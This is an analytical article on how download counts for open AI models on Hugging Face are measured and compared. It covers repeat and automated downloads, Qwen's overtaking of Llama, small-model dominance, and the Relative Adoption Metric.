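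The dashboard's data include repeat downloads by the same user. AI World, a website that charts Hugging Face data, said users do this either to use the model again or to push up its numbers. The Decoder's figures imply about 6.1 billion downloads of new models, nearly three times what Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years. Repeat downloads may not explain the entire difference, because the dashboard may also include a few months after August 2025.

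Models published by individuals and online groups lose the most share when repeat downloads are counted. Together they account for 57.6% of new-model downloads in the paper and 21.1% on the dashboard. This is probably because someone who wants a compressed model for a laptop downloads it once, while servers download the maker's original files repeatedly.

Repeat downloads also seem to inflate Qwen's total more than DeepSeek's. In the ATOM report's series, Qwen had 325.4 million downloads by the start of September 2025, while DeepSeek had 128.2 million even four months later. With repeats removed, DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share. The deduplicated shares exclude Qwen models from before August 2024, but those models would have to account for more than 80% of Qwen's 325.4 million downloads to explain the reversal, which is hard to believe given how popular Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were. Automated systems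 probably download Qwen's models repeatedly far more often than DeepSeek's, many of which are too large for a routine software test.

Repeated requests inflate some makers' totals more than others, and they probably account for some of Qwen's lead in the ATOM report. It is impossible to work out how much from public data. Longpre and colleagues' count stops in August 2025, and 65% of Qwen's 942.1 million downloads came later.

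### Hugging Face's 41%

Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in the past year, more than any other country's. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. Hugging Face did not publish a share for Qwen or explain whether it had removed repeat downloads or whom it credited for derivatives.

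The 41% is much closer to the dashboard's 44.2% than to the paper's 17.1%, which suggests that it includes repeats. The same report puts the combined share of China and the United States at 77.5%, which leaves 22.5% for everyone else, yet it attributes about half of all downloads over the past four years to individuals and to groups without a clear home country. These two figures appear in the same part of the report but are not comparable, because the second comes from Longpre and colleagues' deduplicated data.

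The March report also attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most popular models, which seems to be a misreading of Longpre and colleagues. They give that percentage for a much larger group, the 2,875 different models that were in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. Downloads are still very concentrated. In Friedman's sample of 3,000 models from July 2026, the top 100 had 53.4%.

### Two billion downloads in seven months

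Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, or 2,061 million with every Qwen repository included, according to TNW. It published the count on 14 August in a blog post called *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*. The lower total averages 292 million a month, nearly twice the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand found for February.

Hugging Face's total of 2.045 billion downloads and the ATOM report's 942.1 million overlap only in January and February 2026. The ATOM report counted roughly 240 million downloads in those two months. The rest of its total is from before 2026, and most of Hugging Face's is from after February, so Hugging Face's larger total doesn't contradict the ATOM report's.

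The two counts also cover different models. Lambert and Brand track language models, while Hugging Face's total covers all of Qwen, including Alibaba's embedding, image and speech models. If the tracked models had stayed at their February level until July, they would have had about 1.0 billion downloads in the seven months. The other billion in Hugging Face's total must come from growth and from models outside the ATOM list.

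The spike filter lowers Lambert and Brand's running total, though it does not affect the 2026 data. Alibaba Cloud put Qwen's cumulative downloads on Hugging Face at more than one billion by 21 January 2026, when the ATOM series was still below 788.5 million. The difference of more than 200 million could come from spikes that the filter removed, models that Lambert and Brand do not track, or downloads from before November 2023. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each contributed.

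The one billion figure also conflicts with the Qwen team's own figure of 700 million on 13 January. Reaching a billion eight days later would have required more than 37 million downloads a day, about seven times the February rate for the tracked models. The 700 million figure is close to the ATOM series, so it probably covers only language models, and the one billion figure must cover more than those.

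### Alibaba's three billion

The day after Hugging Face's August report, Bloomberg published a larger number, more than 3 billion downloads, which Alibaba had given in an emailed statement. Outlets paraphrased the statement differently. Rai wrote that Qwen had accumulated the downloads "in the past six months". eWeek called them cumulative downloads across platforms, as did CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a *China Daily* article on the website of China's trade promotion council.

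The 3 billion is almost certainly an all-time total. Alibaba had earlier reported one billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face by 21 January, and Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion from January to July. Both numbers include the first three weeks of January, so subtracting perhaps 100 million for the overlap leaves a little over 2.9 billion at the end of July. At almost ten million a day, Qwen would have passed 3 billion in the first half of August, when Alibaba announced it.

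If all 3 billion downloads had come in six months, about 1 billion would have had to come from other sites, since Hugging Face accounted for only about 2 billion. Qwen's all-time total would then have been over 4 billion, and Alibaba would very likely have announced that number instead.

The mistake spread anyway. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, attributed the figure of 3 billion downloads in six months to Hugging Face's report. Nearly all of the gap between 3 billion and 2.045 billion comes from downloads before 2026, which Hugging Face had no reason to include in a count for the year, but TNW treated the gap as a sign that Alibaba had overstated Qwen's lead.

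The words "across platforms" are harder to explain. The other platforms would include ModelScope, which the Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) describes as China's largest open-source AI community. But Hugging Face's downloads alone come to about 3 billion, which is almost all of the company's total. Either ModelScope adds very little, or the total covers only Hugging Face and news outlets misread it as broader. The coverage gives no separate number for ModelScope, so there is no way to tell which.

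### Qwen's share of everything on the Hub

The embedding model at the top of Friedman's list, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report. That is three-quarters of the Qwen family's total.

The model gets little attention, with only 5,156 likes, the Hub's equivalent of bookmarks. Only one model was in both the top 25 by likes and the top 25 by downloads. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* attributes the difference to developers building small, stable models into products that keep loading them for years. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, before Alibaba had published any Qwen weights.

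This one model's downloads are almost enough to show that Qwen had less than half of all downloads on the Hub in those seven months. Adding Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million to the model's 1.55 billion gives 2.195 billion, more than Qwen's 2.045 billion. Qwen's share would have been only 48% even if nobody had downloaded any other model.

The real share is far lower. *Hugging Face Hub State 2026*, a blog post by the company MoClaw, counted 399.4 million Qwen downloads among the 1,000 most downloaded models, or 18.5% of their total. These are presumably 30-day figures, since they imply only 2.16 billion downloads for all 1,000 models. Qwen's average of 292 million a month would be about 10% of the downloads in Friedman's larger sample, though Qwen was probably above its average by July. A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is that Qwen accounts for 10% to 20% of all downloads on the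 Hub, including repeat downloads.

### Counts from the autumn of 2026

The newest figure for Qwen's share of language model downloads comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article published on 4 October on a website that AI models run with little human involvement. It puts Qwen at 51% of recorded downloads in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. The data come from Model Pulse, a daily record of the Hub's 30-day counters for models in active use.

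The main difference from the ATOM report is that when someone else compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, The Stochastic Parrot credits the downloads to Alibaba, the maker of the original. Such copies accounted for 38% of Qwen's September downloads, compared with 70% of Mistral's and 8% of OpenAI's.

Meta's 40.8 million downloads were 4.6% of the total, so the total must have been about 890 million and Qwen's part about 450 million. Alibaba's own files, not counting copies, had roughly 280 million downloads, or 32% of the total. Lambert and Brand leave out most copies for every maker. Doing the same here would put Qwen's share somewhere above 32%, but the published figures are not detailed enough to calculate it.

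An automated website is a weak source on its own, but this one's numbers are consistent with others. It counted 258 million September downloads for models derived from the work of Nils Reimers, whose base model underlies all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Friedman found 255.4 million for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone in July. The 51% is also the best evidence for the claim that Qwen has more than half of language-model downloads. However, it applies to a month well after the April news coverage and depends on counting copies.

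If downloads of Alibaba's own language models rose steadily from 153.6 million in February to 280 million in September, they came to about 1.3 billion between January and July. The remaining 700 to 800 million of Hugging Face's 2.045 billion would be mostly downloads of embedding models and other models that Lambert and Brand exclude. This estimate is rough because the two lists of language models differ and growth may have been uneven.

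Google's monthly downloads are much higher in this count than in Hugging Face's. The Stochastic Parrot reports 199 million in September, excluding language models, whereas Hugging Face reports 418 million over seven months for all of Google's models, or about 60 million a month. The difference probably comes from BERT, a family of text-analysis models that Google released in 2018. Many later models build on BERT, and its files are in a separate Hub account from Google's main one. Hugging Face's finding that Qwen had nearly five times Google's downloads may therefore depend on which accounts it counted as Google's.

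Hugging Face published another report on 30 November 2026. A detailed Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), includes no new download total for Qwen. It lists 2.44 million downloads for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, both recent American models. By September, Alibaba's own language models were getting that many downloads in a few hours.

### The counts side by side

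The table orders the counts by the last month they cover. In the column on repeats, "Included" means several requests from one user can count as several downloads.

| Count | Period | Models | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | June 2020 to August 2025 | 851,000 of all kinds | One download per user per day | 2.2 billion in total; of new models' downloads, China 17.1%, US 15.8%, Qwen 4.6% |
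| Public dashboard, from The Decoder | 2025, exact months unclear | Popular new models | Included | China 44.2%, US 27.9% |
| Alibaba's January total | Up to 21 January 2026 | Qwen on Hugging Face | Probably included | More than 1 billion |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to February 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Included, but spikes removed before July 2025 | Qwen 942.1 million, 46% |
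| Hugging Face, March report | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated | Probably included | China 41%, US 36.5% |
| MoClaw | Probably 30 days in 2026 | 1,000 most downloaded of all kinds | Included | Qwen 399.4 million, 18.5% |
| Hugging Face, August report | January to July 2026 | All kinds, by maker | Probably included | Qwen 2.045 billion, Google 418 million, Meta 227 million |
| Alibaba's August total | All time, up to August 2026 | Qwen, reportedly on all platforms | Probably included | More than 3 billion |
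| The Stochastic Parrot | September 2026 | Language models, with copies credited to the original maker | Included | Qwen 51%, Meta 4.6% |

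## Why small models make up most of the total

About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The share is even higher for Qwen, and a few small models account for much of its total. Small models get so many downloads partly because they are cheap to run, but also because automated programs load them repeatedly.

### Downloads by size

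Lambert and Brand sort the models they track into seven size classes. The 7–9B class has the most downloads, with 33.8% of the total, and the 1–5B class is close behind. They classify mixture-of-experts models by total size. Such a model uses only a few of its many parts, called experts, for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about three billion at a time, so it needs as much memory as other 35B models but runs much faster.

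The revised version of the study lists the ten most downloaded models in each class on 23 May 2026. The table compares the total for Qwen's models on each list with the total for the strongest rival's models.

| Size class | Most downloaded model | Qwen models in the top ten | Strongest rival in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B, 108 million | 185.9 million | Google, 54.0 million |
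| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, 206.8 million | 681.4 million | Meta, 163.0 million |
| 7–9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 152.4 million | 291.6 million | Meta, 267.9 million |
| 10–50B | GPT-OSS 20B, 68.3 million | 111.0 million | OpenAI, 68.3 million |
| 50–100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 21.6 million | 28.1 million | Meta, 47.9 million |
| 100–250B | GPT-OSS 120B, 37.8 million | 15.4 million | OpenAI, 37.8 million |
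| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1, 24.8 million | 3.8 million | DeepSeek, 71.3 million |

Qwen's lead comes mostly from models under 5B parameters. At 7–9B it is only slightly ahead of Meta, and above 50B it trails in every size class. Lambert and Brand write that the largest models are the only class in which Qwen lacks a significant lead, but their lists suggest the lead shrinks at much smaller sizes.

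The 27 Qwen models on these lists had 1.32 billion downloads. This exceeds the running total of 942.1 million because the lists run almost three months later, and they may also include spikes that the filter removed from the older data. The 15 models with fewer than ten billion parameters accounted for 88% of the 1.32 billion downloads, and five of them accounted for 54%: Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (175 million), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8 million), Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (89.4 million). Those five models' share of all Qwen downloads is somewhat lower, since Alibaba has released hundreds of other models.

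Llama's downloads are also concentrated in small models. Models under 10B parameters account for 80% of the downloads of the 16 Llama models on the lists, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone accounts for 28%.

In February 2026, six Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 8B had 32.9 million downloads, including their compressed versions. That was about as many as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax had combined. Lambert reported in Interconnects that in December, five small Qwen3 models had more downloads than the same six companies combined. The six Qwen3 models made up only 21% of Qwen's February downloads. Many of the rest must have gone to the older Qwen2.5 generation, which still includes three of Qwen's five most downloaded models.

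Small models have an even larger share of downloads when all kinds of models are counted. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), a community article based on data from 1 October 2025, covers makers that together have 80% of all downloads on the Hub. Among those makers' models of known size, models under 1B parameters had 92.5% of downloads. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 figures, reported by theCUBE Research, models under 1B had 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that declare a parameter count, while models above 100B had only about 1%.

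These shares are so high because they include embedding models and classifiers, which are usually tiny. Lambert and Brand's figures show a preference for small models even among language models, where a larger model usually gives better answers.

### A sudden rush for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct

The most downloaded Qwen model in May 2026 was Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that takes both images and text as input. About 90% of its downloads seem to have come in one month.

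AI Tools' *image text to text models*, a listing from early May 2026, shows 186.9 million downloads for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and 8.9 million for the next model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The listing doesn't give a period, but the numbers fit Hugging Face's 30-day counter. They can't be all-time totals, because Lambert and Brand put the 7B model's total at 64.6 million on 23 May. Lambert and Brand's total for the 2B model on the same day is 206.8 million, so only about 20 million of its downloads came outside the period the listing covers.

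The rush also seems to have ended quickly. The model averaged 6.2 million downloads a day over the month, or 72 a second. At that rate, it would have gained another 100 million or so between the listing and 23 May, but its total is too low to include them.

One model therefore had a large effect on Qwen's share that spring. MoClaw's count of 399.4 million Qwen downloads dates from 29 April. If Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct already had about 187 million downloads by then, it accounted for almost half of that count, and without it Qwen's share of downloads among the 1,000 most popular models would have been about 11% instead of 18.5%.

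The rush came too late to have much effect on the ATOM report's headline figures, which end in February. At most about 20 million of the 942.1 million downloads can have come from this model. But it would account for about 9% of the 2.045 billion that TNW reported for the first seven months of 2026.

Nobody appears to have published an explanation. By August, users had opened about a dozen discussions on Qwen's page for the model. The titles are about memory errors, slow answers and security cameras, but not about the download count.

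Automated loading is the most likely cause. The model had only 386 likes in the AI Tools listing, while the 7B model had 1,518 likes and a twentieth as many downloads. Millions of new users would probably have left more likes. Ten thousand machines could have produced all 187 million downloads if each had loaded the model about 620 times a day, or once every 2.3 minutes.

Such a fleet could still have been doing useful work. For example, a company that reads scanned documents might start a fresh copy of the program for every batch of pages. Each copy would send the Hub a new request if it used the standard commands on Qwen's page.

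*Qwen3 VL 2B Instruct* is well suited to this kind of work. One user has uploaded an unmodified copy under the same name and uses it to extract fields and tables from invoices and forms. The user says it is cheap to serve at volume and can follow a table across a page break. The copy also keeps the version fixed for experiments, and its downloads do not count toward Alibaba's original. A fault in the counter is also possible, since Hugging Face's all-time totals had problems the following month.

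### Why developers download small models

Hugging Face attributes small models' lead to cost, speed and the hardware people have. It also says that developers release far more models at small sizes and that automated systems inflate the download counts. Teaching and fine-tuning experiments could also contribute. Some of these explanations have much stronger evidence than others.

Many 7–9B models fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card, which probably explains much of the demand for them. A developer who only wants to check that a program runs would choose a much smaller model, so the large share of 7–9B models suggests that many developers want the most capable model they can run on one card.

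Phones and laptops explain less of the small-model downloads than one might expect, because the ATOM totals mostly leave out converted copies of models. Many people who run models at home use programs such as LM Studio and Ollama, which rely largely on these copies.

Downloads for home use are also fairly low. LM Studio's *Qwen3 VL 2B* shows 938,900 downloads, and Ollama's *qwen3-vl* shows 2.8 million for all sizes of Qwen3-VL together. Even if all of these were for the 2B model, they would be less than 2% of its total on the Hub. Qualcomm's *Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct* lists the model as unsupported on all of the company's mobile chips, so phones are an even weaker explanation for its downloads.

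Teaching and fine-tuning are harder to assess, because Hugging Face doesn't record why someone downloads a model. A small model suits a student using a free online notebook or a researcher repeating an experiment 50 times. But published fine-tuning work can explain only a small part of the total. By August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives. If each had taken 100 downloads to make, that would be 15 million downloads, less than a tenth of what Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct alone had received by May. Unpublished experiments would add to this, perhaps by a lot.

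There is more evidence that automated tests add to small models' downloads. The AI Tools listing includes a model called tiny-Qwen2_5_VLForConditionalGeneration, with 540,000 downloads and no likes. Developers normally build such tiny models only to test software. Lambert and Brand write that a 1.5B model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400B one, partly because automated tests load it so often. They add that tests concentrate on the smallest models in a family because a small model can stand in for every larger one with the same internal design. This could help explain the 108 million downloads of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model.

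Downloads depend on more than size, though. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct is a third the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and belongs to the same generation, but had only a quarter of its downloads. In October 2025, the 1.5B model was the most downloaded language model on the Hub and accounted for 20% of Alibaba's downloads, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. It may be downloaded so often because some widely used program loads it by default.

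Repeat downloads seem to add a great deal to the counts of small Qwen models. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) reports more than 750 million downloads in 2025, including repeats, for Qwen2.5 models of up to 7B. Lambert and Brand's filtered total for all Qwen models from 2023 to the end of 2025 was only about 700 million. The spikes their filter removed may therefore have come largely from small Qwen models.

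But small models remain popular even without the repeats. Hugging Face reports, using data from Longpre and colleagues, that the median size of downloaded models rose from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025. The mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion over the same period, because some users began to download very large models while typical users stayed with small ones. If these figures leave out repeats, as the rest of that study does, repeated tests cannot explain the low median. The figures cover all kinds of models, though, including tiny embedding models, which pull the median down.

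The most plausible explanation is that many developers do prefer small language models, while automated loading multiplies the download counts and determines which of these models rank highest. It is unknown how much of that loading is testing and how much is real work.

### DeepSeek's lead among the largest models

DeepSeek has 47% of the tracked downloads of models above 250B parameters. It has five of the ten places on the May list for this class, and Qwen's only entry, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, comes last. DeepSeek's lead among large models surprised Lambert when he looked at the data in January. He wrote in Interconnects that two versions each of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had been adopted far more than any of Qwen's large models. He considers large models the one area where others can compete with Qwen.

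The ten models on the list had 119.2 million downloads combined, fewer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. But most of them need a server with several expensive processors, so a download may reflect a much larger investment. Lambert mentions American start-ups that fine-tune large open models for their own products, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built its Composer model on a large Chinese one.

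Friedman warns that a ranking by computing power could differ greatly from one by downloads. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, about 60 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. If every download led to the same amount of text, R1's 24.8 million downloads would require about 14 times as much computation as Qwen3-0.6B's 108 million. The amount of text per download varies enormously, so this calculation shows only that download counts are a poor measure of computing power.

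### The Relative Adoption Metric

Since small models collect downloads so easily, a new 120B model with three million downloads may be a greater success than a 1B model with ten million. Lambert and Brand introduced the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to compare models of different sizes more fairly. It divides a model's downloads by those of a successful model of similar size at the same age:

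RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m had t days after its release. The cutoff C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count at the same age in the model's size class, b. Lambert and Brand take the cutoff from a pool of 20 leading models in each class and calculate scores at seven ages between 7 and 365 days.

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release. The tenth most downloaded model in the 1–5B class had 500,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B's score was 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8.

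Lambert and Brand use the tenth-ranked model because a few very popular models would distort an average. For example, the ten models in the May list for 1–5B models average 84 million downloads, while the tenth has 39.4 million, although these are all-time totals. Another 200 million downloads for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct would raise the average to 104 million without changing the tenth model's count.

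These are the scores for some recent models:

| Model | Size class | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5B | 6.97 | 4.80 | 4.09 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10–50B | 10.44 | 8.01 | 8.75 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100–250B | 7.38 | 7.27 | 6.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100–250B | 19.19 | 13.09 | 13.68 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | 100–250B | 16.96 | 14.94 | 10.96 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Over 250B | 4.22 | 10.10 | 5.74 |
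| Z.ai's GLM-5 | Over 250B | 5.93 | 20.21 | 9.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 250B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

GPT-OSS 120B had 2.7 million downloads after 30 days, only slightly more than Qwen3.5-4B. But its size-adjusted score was nearly three times as high, because the cutoff in its size class was only about 206,000 downloads.

All four Qwen3.5 models did well by this measure, and the 35B model did better than the 4B one, so Qwen's success is not limited to the smallest sizes. But two American models were clearly ahead of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in the 100–250B class, and GPT-OSS 120B still scored 20.31 after 180 days. Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models remain relatively popular long after release.

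Hugging Face, citing RAM data, reported in March 2026 that the median top-ten model between 1B and 9B parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median top-ten model above 100B. Much of small models' share of total downloads comes from how many of them there are.

The metric compares models at the same age but not on the same date. Tracked downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a model released in 2026 can more easily pass a cutoff set by models from 2024. This should help Qwen3.5 more than GPT-OSS, which came out half a year earlier, so OpenAI's higher scores are more impressive.

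Some scores also depend on how Lambert and Brand handle gaps in their data. Some models in the pool don't have a long enough record, so the cutoff can be lower at a later age. When it is, they keep the earlier, higher value. Their figures imply that the cutoff for 100–250B models stayed at about 475,000 from day 60 to day 90. During that time, GPT-OSS 120B's downloads grew by 58% and its score rose from 13.68 to 21.68.

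Publishing a model in several file formats can also raise its score, because Lambert and Brand add the downloads together, though their lists of leading models show some formats separately. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had 6.4 million downloads across its formats after 90 days, which gave it a score of 5.85. The main version alone had 3.8 million on 23 May, about a week later, and would have scored roughly 3.5.

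RAM does not remove automated requests, since both numbers in the fraction are ordinary download counts. If tests inflate the counts of all models in a class equally, the effect cancels out, but a burst of requests for one model raises its score in full. DeepSeek-V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days, and Lambert and Brand describe it as an underperformer. Yet their list of 23 May gives it 16 million, when it was still less than 180 days old. The 180-day cutoff is about 1.1 million, so its score would be almost 15. Lambert and Brand do not explain the jump, and RAM cannot show whether it came from late adoption or an automated script.

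## How Qwen overtook Llama

Since late 2023, the most downloaded family of open language models has been first Mistral, then Llama and now Qwen. Qwen passed Llama around 1 September 2025 and was 466 million downloads ahead six months later. Alibaba's range of small models explains much of Qwen's lead over DeepSeek and other Chinese rivals. Its lead over Llama is harder to explain, because Meta and Alibaba both changed several things at about the same time.

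### From Mistral to Qwen

Lambert and Brand's series begins in November 2023, when Europe was about to take the lead. Its position was due entirely to two Mistral models, a 7B model and the larger Mixtral 8x7B.

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the more popular 3.1 versions in July. The Llama 3 range eventually ran from 1B to 405B parameters. By the first quarter of 2025, Meta led in cumulative downloads.

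Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. Lambert and Brand consider this release the turning point, because developers then began making far more derivatives of Qwen. Download totals took longer to change. At the start of March 2025, Chinese makers still had a combined 97 million downloads, a little over half the American total.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July and were 23 million ahead by the end of the month. About a month later Qwen passed Llama, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5, Qwen had about six times as many monthly downloads as Llama.

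These dates are approximate, because both crossings came within weeks of Lambert and Brand's switch from filtered to unfiltered data, and Qwen's first recorded lead over Llama was only 0.5%. Over the next six months, though, the lead grew by about 2.6 million downloads a day. Even if the series were missing 50 million Llama downloads, Qwen would have passed Llama only about three weeks later than recorded.

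The regional totals changed as follows in the year to March 2026:

| Region | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |
| Total | 339 million | 2.04 billion | 6 times |

The end of filtering may account for some of this growth, but it affected all three regions.

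Qwen accounted for most of the growth in Chinese downloads. Even if all 97 million Chinese downloads in March 2025 were Qwen's, it would still have gained another 845 million over the year. That is at least 80% of the Chinese increase and about half of the worldwide increase.

Llama, by contrast, kept gaining downloads at about the same pace. It gained at least 147 million in the six months to the end of August 2025 and 152 million in the next six months, when Qwen gained 617 million. The 147 million is a minimum because it assumes that every American download before March 2025 was Llama's. Qwen therefore overtook Llama mainly by winning new downloads rather than taking Llama's, and an explanation has to show why it won so many.

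### Rivals with some of the same advantages

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese models succeeded mainly because of their quality. He listed licences, model sizes, documentation and contact with developers as secondary reasons. Hugging Face has also stressed frequent releases, and Meta's trouble after Llama 3 may also have contributed.

One way to test these explanations is to look for rivals that had the same advantage but still got few downloads. If there are any, that advantage can't have been enough by itself. The table compares two of the advantages that are easier to check. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets anyone use, change and sell a model with very few conditions.

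| Family | Models below 5B | Licence | Cumulative downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Many | Mostly Apache 2.0 | 942.1 million |
| Llama | Several, but none in Llama 4 | Meta's own terms | 476.0 million |
| DeepSeek | Few | Mostly MIT | 128.2 million by January 2026 |
| Mistral | Few | Apache 2.0 for some models | 124.3 million by January 2026 |
| GPT-OSS | None | Apache 2.0 | 79.0 million |
| Gemma, up to Gemma 3 | Several | Google's own terms | Not published |

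None of these rivals had both many small models and permissive licences throughout, so the comparisons can rule out a single cause more easily than a combination of causes.

### Model quality

Lambert and Brand use two rankings to compare the best open models from each region. On Arena, people choose the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of standard tests into an index.

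China's best open model passed America's on Arena in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and Chinese models extended their lead through January 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese score quadrupled in the 18 months to January 2026, reaching 68.4. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B nearly regained the lead for the United States, but according to Interconnects it finished slightly behind M2, from the Chinese start-up MiniMax.

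The timing fits, since China took the lead in quality about seven months before it took the lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that the quality lead was much smaller than the download lead, but they argue that a small advantage can produce a large difference in adoption because people who need an open model tend to pick the best one available.

Model performance alone doesn't explain Qwen's lead. DeepSeek's V3 model put China ahead on Arena, yet by January 2026 DeepSeek had less than a fifth of Qwen's downloads. M2 scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS 120B, which is in the same size class, but it isn't among the ten most downloaded models in that class. It therefore had at most 3.5 million downloads by late May 2026, compared with 37.8 million for GPT-OSS 120B.

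In Longpre and colleagues' count, which leaves out most repeat downloads, DeepSeek had about twice Qwen's share of new-model downloads. Quality may therefore have strongly influenced which models people tried, while automated systems repeatedly loaded Qwen's small models.

The two rankings also compare only each region's best model, which is usually very large, whereas most downloads are of small models. Qwen2.5's small models may have been better than their American rivals well before V3 came out, though the rankings cannot confirm it. If they were, that would explain why developers were already turning to Qwen in the autumn of 2024.

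Download counts for the 7–9B class provide a rough check on whether developers always move to the best model of a given size. By 23 May 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had averaged about 6.9 million downloads a month since its release, compared with 6.7 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and only 4.9 million for the newer Qwen3-8B. The oldest of the three had the highest average, which suggests that developers don't always switch. Many probably keep a model that works, and automated systems keep loading the one their owners first chose.

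### A full range of sizes

Alibaba's small models are the best explanation for its lead over other Chinese makers. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai have concentrated on larger models, while Qwen covers the whole range of sizes, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Those four companies also had strong models and mostly permissive licences, but they had little to offer someone with a single graphics card.

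DeepSeek is an unusually good test because it occasionally publishes a small model. In October 2025 it released DeepSeek OCR, a 3B model that reads text from images. According to Lambert and Brand, the model had 9.4 million downloads in its first 60 days, compared with 6.3 million for Qwen3.5-4B in its own first 60 days. After 180 days it had 21.4 million, nearly as many as DeepSeek's R1 had collected in 16 months.

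This suggests that DeepSeek's total is low mainly because it publishes few small models. Developers downloaded a small DeepSeek model when one was available. Part of the difference could come from DeepSeek OCR's purpose, since companies that process documents may load it automatically thousands of times. That would still be an advantage of small models, which are the cheapest to run in bulk.

Model size explains much less of Qwen's lead over American makers. The Llama 3 family covered almost the same range of sizes as Qwen2.5, and Google's Gemma 3 included models of 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. Gemma-3-1B-it had 36.5 million downloads by May 2026, not far behind Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's 42.9 million. But Google's 4B model did not make the top ten for 1–5B models, which consisted of seven Qwen models and three Llama models.

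Lambert and Brand found that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 did little to help Google keep up with Qwen. Gemma came in a range of sizes, but that was not enough to keep up. Google also attached its own licence terms to these models, so the comparison cannot show how Gemma would have done with Qwen's licence.

Microsoft's Phi family is a closer test. It consists mostly of small models under the MIT licence, and Microsoft has updated it several times. No Phi model appears in any of Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists. Small size and a permissive licence together were evidently not enough either, although Microsoft offered fewer sizes than Alibaba.

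### Licences and access

Meta's licence terms gave developers good reasons to consider other models. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) examined the terms of Llama 3 in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, a study of discussions on Hugging Face. The licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited using the model's answers to train other models. Products had to credit Llama, and the names of derivative models had to include "Llama 3".

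Developers also had to request access to Llama and share personal details with Meta before they could download it. Some requests were rejected. In a discussion of these rejections that drew 53 replies, several users recommended copies that others had uploaded without the restriction.

Meta's approval requirement for Llama can reduce downloads for reasons largely unrelated to the legal terms. An automated test can load most Qwen models without an account, but a gated model requires an approved account and an access key on the test server. A developer who only needs a small model for a test therefore has an obvious reason to choose Qwen. This may be one of the most important effects of Meta's policy on the download count, but nobody seems to have measured it.

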